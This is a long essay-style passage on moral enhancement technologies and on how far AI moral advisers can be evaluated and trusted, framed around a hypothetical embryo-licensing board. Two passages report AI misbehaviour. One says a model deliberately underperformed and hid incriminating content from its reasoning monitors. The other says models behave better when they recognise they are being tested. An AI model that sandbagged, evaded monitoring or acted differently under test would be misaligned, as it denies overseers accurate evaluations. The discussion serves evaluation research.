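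John Danaher replies in *Moral Enhancement and Moral Freedom* (2018) that moral freedom is probably not good in itself. He calls it an "axiological catalyst", meaning that it makes good things better and bad things worse. A gift is better if the giver chose to give it, and a killing is worse if the killer chose to commit it. On this view, Alex's freedom made his crimes worse, and it would have been worth keeping only for the good he might later have done with it. Danaher also doubts that moral enhancement has to undermine moral freedom.

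Alex's treatment is a poor model for some kinds of enhancement. Savulescu and Persson describe an Oxford mathematician who walks past a beggar every day. After taking a drug that helps him imagine other people's suffering, he gives her an apple rather than money, which he thinks she would use unwisely. The mathematician is still weighing reasons, whereas Alex can't hit back when people attack him, however good his reasons.

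In *Better Living Through Chemistry*, Sparrow thinks that Savulescu and Persson fail to distinguish several kinds of change. A sedative gas can stop an assault, but it does not make the attacker a better person. Ecstasy can make people feel compassion, and whisky can make them brave, but the same feelings would lead them to act badly in other situations. Many accounts of morality, especially Kantian ones, require a person to act for the right reasons. Sparrow's test is whether the motive depends on those reasons, so someone who helps a person in need should not feel moved in the same way if there is no need.

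The licensing board could apply this test to the company's edit. Suppose an edited girl no longer hits a boy who bumps into her by accident, but still fights one who is holding her brother under water. Her aggression has become more responsive to reasons. If she fights neither boy, the edit has made her more like Alex. In a trial that only counted assaults, both outcomes would count as successes. Sparrow expects consequentialists, who judge conduct by its results, to be more willing to call any such reduction in assaults an enhancement.

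### Changing one intention

Young also questions whether the machine's intervention makes sense, given established views of how beliefs and desires lead to intentions and actions. A man might want his sister's inheritance and believe that poisoning her would get it. If the machine deletes only his intention to poison her, he still has the desire and the belief, and may form the same intention a minute later. Each time, he would find himself dropping a plan he still thought was good, which is not much like changing his mind.

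To keep him from starting again, the machine would have to make him less greedy, convince him that the police would catch him, or give him a horror of killing. Savulescu and Persson choose the horror, which makes the intervention easier to understand because people do sometimes abandon a plan out of sudden revulsion. But the machine has given him a new motive, and its designers would have to say whether it lasts. If it fades, he may go back to the poison. If it stays, he has become a somewhat different person, perhaps one who can no longer put down a sick dog. Young argues that every technology that intervenes directly in moral conduct has to answer such objections. Editing an embryo avoids the puzzle about deleting a single intention, because it changes dispositions before the child has any plans, but for that reason its effects are broad.

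### Who controls the machine

Sparrow argues that freedom depends on whether other people hold power over you, as well as on which options you have. He draws on Philip Pettit's example of a slave with a kind master. The master never interferes, but the slave still isn't free, because the master could interfere at any time. The God Machine has the same power over everybody, because the methods it uses to prevent murder could control any other choice. Sparrow concludes that people under it would have no freedom left.

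This is also why Sparrow rejects the comparison between biological treatment and moral education. Savulescu and Persson see little difference between making a child more sympathetic with a drug and doing it with stories and punishments. But a child can, in principle, ask the parents who teach her for their reasons, and she may eventually give them better ones. A treatment acts on her even if her objections have no answer. On Sparrow's view, two children could have identical brains but differ in how free they are, because one was taught and the other was treated.

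Persson and Savulescu think the comparison with slavery is exaggerated, because laws also restrict people, yet citizens of a decent state are not slaves. They suggest that an elected assembly could review the machine regularly and decide borderline cases. Some acts, such as killing or torturing innocent people without their consent, would be permanently forbidden, and others would be permanently allowed. The machine would stop assembly members who were about to vote to change either group.

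This makes Sparrow's objection stronger. Constitutions also prevent a majority from making some decisions, but a court that strikes down a law does so in public and gives reasons, which people can criticise. The God Machine would change the minds of the people making the decision. A system with a veto over embryo licences would leave the licensing board much freer. Its members would know the system had blocked their decision, would still believe they were right, and could ask parliament to remove the veto.

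### Changing people or steering them

In *Why Internal Moral Enhancement Might Be Politically Better than External Moral Enhancement* (2016), Danaher compares two ways of improving conduct. Internal enhancement changes how the brain processes morally important information or starts an action. External enhancement uses cues and signals in a person's surroundings, such as a warning on an angry man's phone to walk away. Danaher argues that external enhancement, which may already be common, threatens the legitimacy of political decisions, and that internal enhancement is likely to be better for it.

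His view conflicts with a common intuition that interfering with the brain is always worse. He also has to explain why the difference matters, given Neil Levy's parity principle, which is roughly that changes to the brain and to the surroundings deserve the same moral treatment if they are otherwise alike. Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, finds that critics of moral enhancement face a similar difficulty. An objection based on relations between people, like Sparrow's, may escape a powerful criticism of Harris's argument, but it is harder to reconcile with the parity principle.

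Danaher's preference looks right for the licensing board. A member who took a drug that helped her attend to other people's suffering would still have to read the application, argue with her colleagues and explain her vote. An AI system could change the same vote by putting the most alarming study at the top of the file and filling in "refuse" as the default answer, and she might never know why she voted as she did.

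It looks wrong for the children. The edit is internal, and a child cannot refuse or undo it. Better street lighting and more police patrols are external, and citizens can see them, complain about them and vote to remove them. So it seems to matter less whether a change happens inside the brain than whether the people it affects can find out about it, argue against it and reverse it. The God Machine does badly on all three counts, because it works inside the brain under outside control and hides each intervention from the person it changes.

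### If nobody can check the machine

The story assumes that the machine has the right standard of gross wrongdoing and predicts people's actions correctly. A standard based on prison sentences would often be wrong. Under a federal law of 1850, Americans who hid people escaping from slavery could go to prison for six months. A God Machine enforcing that law would have made them hand the fugitives over, or at least turn them away, and believe the decision was their own. People also sometimes discover that a law is unjust because somebody breaks it, which the machine would prevent.

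The permanent list that Persson and Savulescu proposed in 2016 does not depend on the criminal law, but someone must still interpret it. Some people believe that a human embryo is an innocent person. Embryo selection often leaves spare embryos, which clinics may destroy, so according to that belief the machine should stop doctors and parents from selecting embryos. If its designers decided that an embryo is not a person, the machine would protect what those people regard as killing. Either way, no later assembly could correct the list.

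The designers would have to get this right before anyone had improved their own morals. *Moral enhancement wont work for the very reason it is claimed to be desirable* (2014), a post on an Oxford ethics blog, argues that moral enhancement in general faces this problem, because policies that people write before they are enhanced will reflect the defects the policies are supposed to cure. Sparrow calls it a bootstrapping problem. He thinks a society with institutions good enough to control such technology safely would probably not need it.

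Even with the right standard, the machine could misread people. Suppose a country has 60 million inhabitants, of whom 600 would commit murder in a given year if nothing stopped them. Suppose also, using invented error rates, that the machine catches 99% of the 600 and mistakenly intervenes against one in 1,000 other people. It prevents 594 murders and changes the minds of about 60,000 people who were not going to murder anyone, so only about 1% of its interventions are correct. For half of them to be correct, it could wrongly intervene against only one innocent person in roughly 100,000 each year. If it checked everyone once a day, that would mean one mistake in about 37 million checks.

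Many of these mistakes might do little harm. A man who forgets a grudge he would never have acted on has not lost much, and plenty of people would accept a hundred such errors to save a life. But a machine that looks for intentions to cause serious injury might also stop a surgeon about to cut into a patient. If 1% of the mistaken interventions led to a death in this way, the machine would cause 600 deaths and prevent 594. Intervening before a person has decided, as in the 2016 version, would probably produce more mistakes, because people often consider things they then reject.

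Murder statistics would show whether the machine was stopping murderers, but not how often it was wrong, because a prevented murder and a mistaken intervention both end with someone deciding not to do something. Its operators could count the errors by letting it record predictions for a year without acting on them, but they would have to let people die whom the machine could have saved.

Without such checks, the claim that the benefit to victims outweighs the loss of freedom has no support, since nobody would know how large either was. The comparison with law fails too, because citizens can read a law, challenge it in court and, if necessary, disobey it. Persson and Savulescu consider that the machine might malfunction. They reply that believers trust a God who allows children to be tortured, and that the machine might turn out to be more reliable, but this is not evidence that the machine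 works.

The argument about credit holds up better. If the machine never interfered with the woman who decided not to poison her husband, she deserves praise for her decision, even if the machine's standard is wrong and its predictions are poor. But the praise she deserves is not a reason to install the machine.

Voluntary connection also remains a partial defence of the machine, since people may take risks with their own minds. Ulysses, however, knew what the Sirens did to sailors, could see the ropes, and trusted his crew to untie him once the ship had passed. Someone who connected to a machine nobody could check would not know which of her decisions it would change. Savulescu and Persson would let adults disconnect, but a faulty machine could also remove her wish to do so, and she would think staying was her own decision.

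## Can we tell what an AI system values and how it reasons about right and wrong?

Before the licensing board relies on a language model, it needs to find out how the model judges. This is difficult because the model's values may include tendencies that its answers so far have not revealed. Contested moral questions also have no agreed answers, so even if the board could see every answer the model would ever give, it might not know which were right.

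Either obstacle can exist without the other. Nobody can follow all the calculations of a strong chess program, but anyone can count how often it wins. Anyone could see how a points system for embryo licences works if it added points for assaults prevented and subtracted points for medical risks, but the board could still argue for years about whether the points are right. A language model that judges embryo edits presents both obstacles.

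Almost everyone agrees that torturing a child for fun is wrong, and a model that denied it would fail any sensible test. Cases like this, where people agree on the answer, can expose a bad system. They are less help in identifying a good one, because the board wants advice on cases that people disagree about.

### Marking the answers

Most tests present a model with a moral situation and compare its answer with what people think. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar criticise this focus in *Beyond Verdicts*. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models with people on detailed, real-life dilemmas and found that the models' judgements matched human ones where there was a strong consensus. Where people were divided, the models did not reproduce the range of opinion and relied on a narrower set of values. A prompt that encouraged them to consider more values reduced the gap substantially. An edit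 to reduce aggression is a divisive case, so a board that asked such a model for the relevant considerations might get only one side's reasons without realising that others were missing.

A model may also give a matching answer by reproducing conclusions from the many online discussions of famous dilemmas, without being able to handle a new case. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem in a 2026 *Nature* article, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises. They list two more difficulties. A moral answer depends on many interacting considerations, some of them not moral, and one model can answer from several incompatible moral standpoints. An article from the University of Alabama at Birmingham, where their co-author Joshua May works, gives organ allocation as an example of a decision that calls for better evidence than current tests provide.

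Test questions are also tidier than real ones. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, object that most tests use prepackaged scenarios that highlight the morally important facts. In the company's application, the important fact might be in a footnote, such as one saying that its trial counted only assaults reported to the police. Kilov and colleagues want to test whether a model notices such features, weighs them, gives reasons, reaches a coherent judgement and recognises when it needs more information. *Position* (2026) similarly argues that evaluations have mostly examined which values models reflect and have neglected whether models can work out what those values require in practice. A model whose answers suggest that it cares a good deal about a child's freedom might still overlook how an edit would restrict that freedom.

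One response is to mark the reasoning as well as the verdict. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) does this with 1,000 dilemmas, each with a marking scheme written by philosophers. A language model checks each answer against the scheme. Leading models scored only about 60–75%.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think that these scores underrate the models. The philosophers had listed the points a good analysis might make, while the models had written ordinary answers, which leave things out. So Zhu and Lazar had models do the philosophers' task of writing marking schemes, for 100 of the dilemmas. The schemes written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 84–89% of what the philosophers had included. For a second comparison, with 11 models and 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar chose dilemmas in which the philosophers seemed to have most to add.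 They still counted 5,748 points that only the model had raised and 2,542 that only the philosopher had raised.

This is good evidence that models know which considerations people bring to a moral problem, but weaker evidence that they weigh those considerations well. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, covered 86% of the philosophers' points, slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the task hardly separates weak models from strong ones. Many of the models' extra points were advice about how to think, such as telling facts from assumptions. The models raised about 2.3 times as many points as the philosophers, but only about 1.4 times as many without the two categories that cover practical wisdom and humility about one's knowledge. The philosophers raised slightly more points than the models about consequences, and about three times as many about general duties and rights.

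Zhu and Lazar also argue that 44% of the philosophers' criteria were narrower than the test's own rules allowed. Rewriting them raised the average score of 13 models from 71% to 89%. But GPT-5.4 picked out and rewrote the criteria, Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes, and both were among the models tested. More general criteria are also easier to meet. More basically, Zhu and Lazar note that there are no human scores on the original task. A philosopher who took the test might also get 60%.

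### Changing the wording

Consistency checks test a model's moral reasoning without requiring anyone to mark its answers right or wrong. If another language model does the marking, somebody must first establish that the marker is competent, which *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) calls an acute bootstrapping problem. The paper proposes checking instead whether a model picks out the same moral features after a change that should make no moral difference. For example, the board could submit the same application under two company names. If the model recommended a licence for one company and a refusal for the other, the members could all agree that something was wrong, whatever they thought of embryo editing.

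Models have done badly on some of these checks. Zhu and Lazar, who are otherwise optimistic, cite experiments by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

Many people think some other changes should matter. A law-abiding man might refuse to smuggle medicine for a stranger but do it for his own child. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, started from 302 dilemmas about whether to break a moral rule. Where it made sense, they wrote versions that spelled out the benefit of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with family. They asked 22 models about each dilemma 60 times, varying the phrasing and order of the options so that the effects of format would average out.

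In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually kept to the rule. The added context made nearly all of them more likely to break it, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points, and the strict models shifted about as much as the lenient ones. In a survey of 132 people using 20 of the scenarios, context shifted people's answers too. But their answers shifted most when the victim was close to them (12 points) and least when the benefit was spelled out (8 points), whereas spelling out the benefit had the largest effect on most models. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily respond to the context as people did. So even if a model had matched the board on every routine application, members could not assume that it would respond as they would to the first one that came with a letter from a murdered woman's parents.

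It is not obvious which of these shifts are faults. It is acceptable for a father to put his own child first, but not for a licensing board to favour a minister's child. A consistency check therefore requires moral agreement about which changes ought to matter, though this is usually easier to reach than agreement about the answers. Consistent values can also be terrible. A model that always sided with the applicant would pass the check with the two company names. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) proposes testing structural conditions for moral competence, instead of closeness to human answers, before anyone settles which values a system should have. That order makes sense, as long as nobody assumes that a system that passes these tests also has good values.

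### Yielding to pressure

If the model refused, the company's lawyers might tell it that leading experts disagree and ask it to think again. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, studied how nine models respond to such pressure, using 972,000 responses. They asked two-option questions about facts or morality, with each option the right answer in half of them. They then added, without giving any reason, that experts or most people favoured a particular option.

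A model should ideally yield more often when the pressure is towards the right answer. Kim and Flanigan measure this with a ratio:

A = (share of wrong answers corrected under helpful pressure) ÷ (share of right answers abandoned under misleading pressure)

A measures how selectively a model changes its answers. If A is 1, you can't infer from a changed answer whether it improved. With the most strongly worded remarks, A averaged 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones. Models that were more accurate on factual questions were more selective about changing their factual answers, but not their moral ones.

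The moral result is less damaging than it looks. Before any pressure, the models agreed with the test's moral answers only 50.3% of the time, which is what guessing would achieve. Helpful and misleading remarks both push against a model's first answer. If that answer is unrelated to the one the test counts as right, we would expect the model to yield about equally often to both kinds of remark, however well or badly it understands morality. Kim and Flanigan do not claim that the test's answers are the moral truth. They also tested models that were old by the time the paper appeared, namely GPT-4o, its smaller version, and models from the Llama, Qwen3 and Mistral families.

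The amount of yielding is harder to explain away. On average, the models abandoned 37% of the moral answers that the test counted as right in response to a remark that contained no argument. GPT-4o abandoned 13% of them and GPT-4o-mini 68%. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average to 51%. Telling them to judge independently of other people's opinions lowered it to 16%, but reduced useful corrections by about as much. A board would want a model that changes its answer when a lawyer makes a good argument, but not when the lawyer merely persists. Counting how often a model gives way cannot show whether it does this, because a model that never changed its answers would score perfectly.

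### Reading the written reasoning

A model's written reasons can be worth assessing even if they did not produce its answer, but in that case they are a poor guide to what it values. Kim and Flanigan examined 500 pieces of written reasoning from cases in which a model gave in to misleading pressure. In about a third of those on factual questions, the reasoning reached the right conclusion but the model then gave the wrong answer. This happened in only 16% of those on moral questions. Usually the pressure had distorted the reasoning as well as the answer, so the two agreed.

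Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, compared the reasons that models state with the actions they choose. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including the case of Heinz, whose wife will die unless he steals a drug he cannot afford. Language models classified more than 600 responses using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. People at the lowest stages reason about punishment and self-interest, those at stage 4 about law and social order, and those at stages 5 and 6 about abstract principles. Typically, about half of human responses are at stage 4 and a fifth are at stages 5 and 6. In this study, 86% of the models' responses were at stages 5 and 6, and the smallest models did nearly as well as the largest.

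Kasat and colleagues suspect "moral ventriloquism", in which training has taught models to talk like people with mature moral judgement without giving them the judgement. They admit that the argument may be circular. Developers reward models for talking about rights and dignity, and the same language scores at Kohlberg's highest stages, so models are likely to score highly whether or not they have mature judgement. They also argue from the fact that each model stayed at nearly the same stage in every dilemma, which they interpret as a failure to respond to the problem. But a person who respected other people's rights in both a lifeboat dilemma and a pharmacy dilemma would also score at the same stage in both.

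The models did better when the researchers compared their reasons with their chosen actions. The two were strongly associated overall, at 0.61 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). A minority of models often gave high-stage reasons for what the researchers considered low-stage choices. GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B had the largest gaps, and large models trained specifically to reason, such as DeepSeek R1, had the smallest. These gaps are hard to interpret because Kohlberg classified people by their reasons, not their decisions. Heinz might steal the drug because life matters more than property, or because he is afraid of what his wife's family will say. The models also only stated their choices in text and had no chance to act on them.

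Developers also read models' reasoning to catch misbehaviour while the model is working, but this is becoming less reliable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September, reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. In some tests, Astra deliberately underperformed without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI adds that its evidence comes mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has not seen messages hidden in innocent-looking text.

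OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, and a model can behave better and still be harder to monitor. But if the flags depended on reading the model's reasoning, better behaviour and less revealing reasoning would both reduce them, and OpenAI could not tell from the count alone how much each had contributed.

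### Looking inside the model

Researchers can bypass what a model writes by examining its activations, the numbers that it computes internally as it processes a text. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, did this with 14 models of between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They used a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. To find how a model represents care, they gave it short scenarios in which care was at stake, and others in which it was not. If h stands for the list of activations at one layer of the model, the direction for care is:

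v = (average h for care scenarios) − (average h for the other scenarios)

They then gave the models Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral concern, without the labels, and measured how far each post's activations pointed in each direction. The models told the concerns apart in much the same way as people do. This structure appeared while the models were learning to predict text, and later training changed parts of it.

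A pattern in the activations might have no influence on the answers, just as a car's temperature gauge has no influence on its engine. To test this, Yu and colleagues added αv to the activations h while the models were running, where α sets the strength of the change. The models' moral answers shifted predictably, which shows that representations of moral concepts affect what the models write. This is one of the better replies to the suspicion that models only imitate moral language.

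Having a concept is different from being guided by it in the right way. A con man needs to understand honesty very well to deceive people. Finding a direction for care would show the board that a model registers harm to a child, but not how much weight the model gives that harm against public safety. The board could learn more by altering that direction and measuring how large a change turns a refusal into a licence. But researchers find only the values they look for, so a search for five moral concerns would probably miss any tendency to favour the developer's business partners.

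These methods also need access that the board may not have. Yu and colleagues used models that anyone can download, whereas customers of a closed commercial model see only its output. Sauter and Schirmer used a similar technique to make models more or less sensitive to context, so the company running a model could in principle adjust the model's moral judgement without telling the board. Even complete access would remove only one of the two obstacles. If the board discovered that the model counted one prevented assault as equal to a certain loss of assertiveness in a child, it would still have to decide whether that trade-off was right.

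### When the test is over

For several years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the conditions of an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but regulators learned very little from them about the cars' emissions on the road. Language models can create a similar problem without anyone intending it. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported in September 2025 that models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they seemed to be in a test. The models behaved better when they recognised this, and experiments that varied their awareness of being tested suggested that it was partly the cause.

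This can happen without any plan to deceive. If developers train the model on situations that share a feature, such as being short, neatly written dilemmas with two options, its good behaviour may come to depend on that feature. But an application to the board would be hundreds of pages long, and the model might discuss it with the staff for weeks.

Large numbers of tests do not solve the problem. If a model gave acceptable advice in all 1,000 of its test cases, and these were a random sample of the cases it would meet in use, the board could be 95% confident that it would fail in fewer than about three cases in 1,000. A model with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of a perfect score. But if the model can tell tests from real applications, the calculation applies only to its behaviour in tests, and running a million more would only make the estimate of that behaviour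 more precise.

The board could make the test and the real work look the same. For a year, it could give the model every genuine application and keep the model's advice sealed until members had voted. The model would then be unable to tell the test from the real work, at least if its instructions were the same as they would be later. But the board would have only its own votes to compare with the advice. The comparison would show whether the model judges as the board does, but not which of them was wrong when they disagreed.

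### Building a model from people's judgements

One could build an AI system from values that people have stated, instead of trying to discover a system's values. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021) propose this for kidney transplants in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*. They describe a surgeon who was woken at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to choose which patient would get a dead donor's kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read the patients' files, and presumably liked some patients more than others.

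The proposal begins with surveys that ask the public and medical staff which facts about a patient should and should not influence the choice. Researchers tidy the answers, add considerations that ethicists have suggested, and check the list with new participants. In early results, nearly everyone agreed that urgency, waiting time and the chance of success should count, and that race, religion and wealth should not. People disagreed about dependants and criminal records.

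Participants then choose between pairs of invented patients for whom these considerations conflict, or toss a coin if they see no important difference. A program uses the choices to work out how much each consideration matters to each person. In the simplest version, a surgeon's choices might imply that an extra year of life expectancy is worth 1 point and a year on the waiting list 3 points. A patient who would live ten years longer would then outscore one who had waited three years longer, by 10 points to 9. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg think real judgements are more complicated. Having five children may count in a patient's favour, but perhaps not if the patient has been convicted of abusing children.

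The last step is to correct for errors that the participants would recognise. To reduce bias, researchers hide facts such as race and check for substitutes, such as postcodes, that would reintroduce it. To measure the effect of ignorance, they give some participants more information than others and see how the choices change. To test for confusion, they vary the number of facts given about each patient. The program can then predict what the surgeon would say if he were informed, clear-headed and impartial. If it disagrees with him at 3 a.m., he has a reason to think again and perhaps ask a colleague, but Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg do not want the program to make the decision.

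Such a program largely avoids the problem of hidden values, because people supply the considerations and can, if the method works, inspect how the program combines them. But it does not give them known correct answers against which to check its judgements. Demaree-Cotton, Earp and Savulescu explain why with an example from medicine in *How to use AI ethically for ethical decision-making* (2022). A program can become better than radiologists at finding lung cancer in early scans because its training includes scans on which doctors missed a cancer that later evidence revealed. Ethics has no comparable later evidence to show, for example, that a kidney should have gone to a different patient.

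Demaree-Cotton and colleagues were criticising a different system, which Meier and colleagues had proposed training on the verdicts of hospital ethics committees. They argued that it could at best imitate those committees, although pooling the verdicts of many committees might cancel out some mistakes. They also doubted that a program trained on easy cases would be right about hard ones, such as whether to put a child through three months of painful intensive care for a tiny chance of an acceptable life. They nevertheless suggest training systems on very large samples of ordinary people's judgements about simple cases.

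Their objection applies only partly to the kidney program. The program might well improve on the surgeon's judgements by his own standards, because it removes the effects of tiredness and favouritism. But it could not correct a mistake that well-informed, impartial people share. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept this, and claim only that such people's judgements are evidence of what is right.

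For embryo editing, even the correction for ignorance would soon reach its limit. No researcher could tell survey participants what it is like to grow up with an edit against aggression, because nobody has grown up with one.

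## When is it reasonable to follow moral advice you cannot check?

The licensing board might follow an AI moral adviser whose values it cannot verify, just as people take an umbrella when a forecaster predicts rain, without checking the calculations. Philosophers disagree about whether it is reasonable to follow moral advice in this way. Most of them wrote about human advisers, but their arguments apply to AI advisers with little change.

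### Taking a moral view on trust

Someone wondering whether to eat meat can ask a friend whether animals suffer and simply believe the answer, but it seems odder to do the same when asking whether eating meat is wrong. In *Moral Testimony*, Hills (2013) calls a moral claim that comes without reasons "pure moral testimony" and asks what could be wrong with trusting it if doing so gives you knowledge.

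Hills argues that people distrust moral testimony because it passes on a conclusion without moral understanding. She rejects the explanation that there is no moral knowledge to pass on, because people who believed that ought to stop making moral judgements altogether, whereas people who distrust moral testimony usually want to make up their own minds. To understand why an act is wrong, you must be able to follow an explanation, give one in your own words, reach the conclusion from the reason, and supply the reason when someone tells you the conclusion. You must also be able to do the last two in similar cases. People acquire these abilities through practice, much as they learn to swim. A board member who believes "refuse this licence" on trust may be right about this company, but she won't know what to do when the next company applies with an edit that spares the capacity for self-defence.

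Hills also thinks that an act has moral worth only if the person does it for the reasons that make it right. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him to does the right thing, but his act has no moral worth. *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* quotes Hills's 2009 description of a virtuous person as "her own moral compass", in contrast to someone who merely has access to one. An AI moral adviser would at best give the board that access.

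The moral worth of a decision matters less for the board than for a private person, because an edited child has to live with the result either way. Understanding still matters to the board because it has to explain its decisions to parents and citizens, and citing the system's advice explains very little.

Even critics of moral deference allow it in some cases. Howell (2014), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, accepts that people who can't otherwise learn a moral fact without great sacrifice should perhaps almost always defer, since they might otherwise do something wrong. He claims only that it would have been better to know without deferring. Knutzen, in *Deference and Ideals of Practical Agency*, describes a presumption against moral deference that other reasons can override. He thinks it is generally worse to keep a moral belief on trust than to acquire it that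 way. A student may reasonably accept a professor's moral conclusion in class, but it is disappointing if the professor's word is still his only reason for believing it twenty years later. It would not be disappointing if the belief were about the habits of arctic foxes. Knutzen adds that even the initial deference needs some urgency, because otherwise people can suspend belief and keep thinking, as the board usually can by adjourning.

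Another explanation is that moral experts are hard to find. Hills, citing Sarah McGrath among others, notes that nobody accredits them and that widespread disagreement should lower our confidence in every candidate. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), McGrath raises a puzzle for moral realists, who believe in objective moral facts. If ethics is like other fields of inquiry, why should deferring to experts be normal in those fields and suspicious in ethics? *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that moral deference looks suspicious because it resembles deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to know than you are.

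None of this entitles people to trust their own moral judgement instead. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, takes McGrath's arguments to imply that he cannot regard his own moral judgement as more credible than other people's. Hills makes the similar point that doubts about the reliability of moral judgement apply equally to one's own.

### The risk of refusing to defer

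Karen Jones, whom Hills quotes, describes a man called Peter who is committed to opposing sexism but recognises only blatant cases. When women explain why something is sexist, he often can't see the force of their reasons. Jones thinks he should have accepted their word that certain men were sexist. If he had insisted on understanding first, other people would have suffered the consequences.

Enoch (2014) argues in *Moral Deference* that people have a duty to minimise their risk of acting wrongly, at least when other things are equal, so deferring to a moral expert is sometimes admirable and even obligatory. Suppose a board member would decide wrongly in 30% of difficult cases and an expert in 10%. If she refuses to defer, she triples the risk of wrongdoing. Enoch's duty concerns her own conduct, but here she mostly risks wronging other people, either the edited children or the victims of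 assaults that the edit would have prevented. Knutzen finds this reasoning compelling and says that refusing to defer can amount to unjustified recklessness.

Enoch also explains why deference makes people uneasy. The emotions connected with moral judgement respond to the particular things that are good or bad, such as a child's pain, rather than to the fact that something is wrong. He thinks the unease extends to all opaque evidence about morality. If a lamp lit up whenever someone was about to do wrong, relying on it would feel as strange as relying on a friend's word, even if it had never failed, because the light would not show what was wrong with the act.

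If Enoch is right, people should feel uneasy about an opaque AI adviser but may still have a duty to follow it. The argument depends on good grounds for thinking the adviser is less likely to be wrong than they are. Without such grounds, following it may increase the risk of acting wrongly.

### Recognising an expert

People often have to recognise expertise they don't have themselves. A patient who knows no medicine can ask how a surgeon's earlier patients fared, whether other surgeons agree, whether the surgeon can explain the operation, and who will answer for a mistake.

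Moral advice is harder to check than a weather forecast. Anyone can test whether a forecaster is reliable by counting whether it rains on about 70% of the days for which she gave a 70% chance. But the philosopher Cholbi argues that we cannot specify the knowledge or the testimony that makes someone a moral expert without relying on moral theory. So if one board member cares only about consequences and another gives priority to rights, they may judge the same adviser's record differently.

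Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023), in *Artificial moral experts*, are more hopeful. They suggest looking at how often a candidate expert answers moral questions correctly and how well people have done by following the advice. They mention a man who reacts impulsively and, once he has calmed down, comes to agree with his friend. He has evidence that the friend anticipates his calmer judgement.

The board could look for similar evidence by extending the sealed-advice trial described earlier. Suppose its members disagreed with the adviser on 40 of 200 applications. A year later they could reconsider those 40, along with some on which they had agreed with it, using better information but still without seeing the advice. If they reversed 30 of the 40 decisions, that would count in the adviser's favour, provided they rarely reversed the decisions on which they had agreed with it. Otherwise the result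 would show only that the members often change their minds.

Even a good result would cover only the kinds of application in the trial and the version of the model that the board had tested. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that developers may retrain a system within weeks or months, before anyone has fully reviewed the previous version. The board also could not wait decades to see how the first edited children turned out.

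Agreement among advisers is valuable when their errors are independent. Suppose three advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three are right in 51.2% of cases and all three are wrong in 0.8%, so a unanimous answer is right about 98% of the time. If they always give the same answer as one another, a unanimous answer is right only 80% of the time. If they copy a common source in half of all cases and judge independently in the rest, a unanimous answer is right about 86% of the time.

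Language models from different companies are probably much more alike than three independent judges would be. They learn from much of the same public text, and their developers reward similar kinds of answers. In the experiments on breaking moral rules, added context pushed nearly all of the 22 models in the same direction. This doesn't prove that they share errors, because good judges also agree when they are right. The board could find out more by testing models on cases with an uncontroversial answer. If two models each got 10% of these cases wrong and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 1%. If both were wrong on the same 8%, consulting the second model would add very little. The board would still have to assume that the same pattern held for contested cases, where nobody can count the errors.

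Human ethicists who studied under the same professors have a milder version of this problem. Agreement between a model and people who reached their views by different routes, such as disability campaigners and former prisoners, would be more informative, as long as they hadn't all consulted the model first. If similar models disagree about an application despite their shared training, the board has a good reason to look at it more closely.

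Language models seem strongest at explanation. Rodríguez-López and Rueda hold that a moral expert must be able to explain the reasons for different courses of action, and they think non-experts can recognise a good argument. Explanations can also help the board judge an adviser's competence. Suppose the adviser recommends refusal because the edit would leave children unable to defend themselves. In the spirit of Hills's requirement that understanding carry over to similar cases, the board could change the application so that the edit no longer affected self-defence. If the adviser still recommended refusal but gave a new reason, its first reason was not a reliable guide to its advice. Members could also ask for the best case on the other side. If they found it equally convincing, they could infer little from the adviser's fluency about which side was right.

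Accountability is the hardest condition for a machine to meet. A surgeon who gives careless advice may lose her licence, so she has a motive to be careful. Wood and Rebera argue that an AI system can take over the functions of a human role but never the responsibility, which people must redistribute among themselves. The board would therefore have to hold the developer to account. A court would struggle to penalise a company for bad moral advice, since someone would first have to show the advice was bad. It could more easily penalise a company that hid failed tests or replaced the model without telling the board. Such penalties would make the other evidence more trustworthy, but they wouldn't show that the adviser judges well.

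### Replacing your reasons or adding to them

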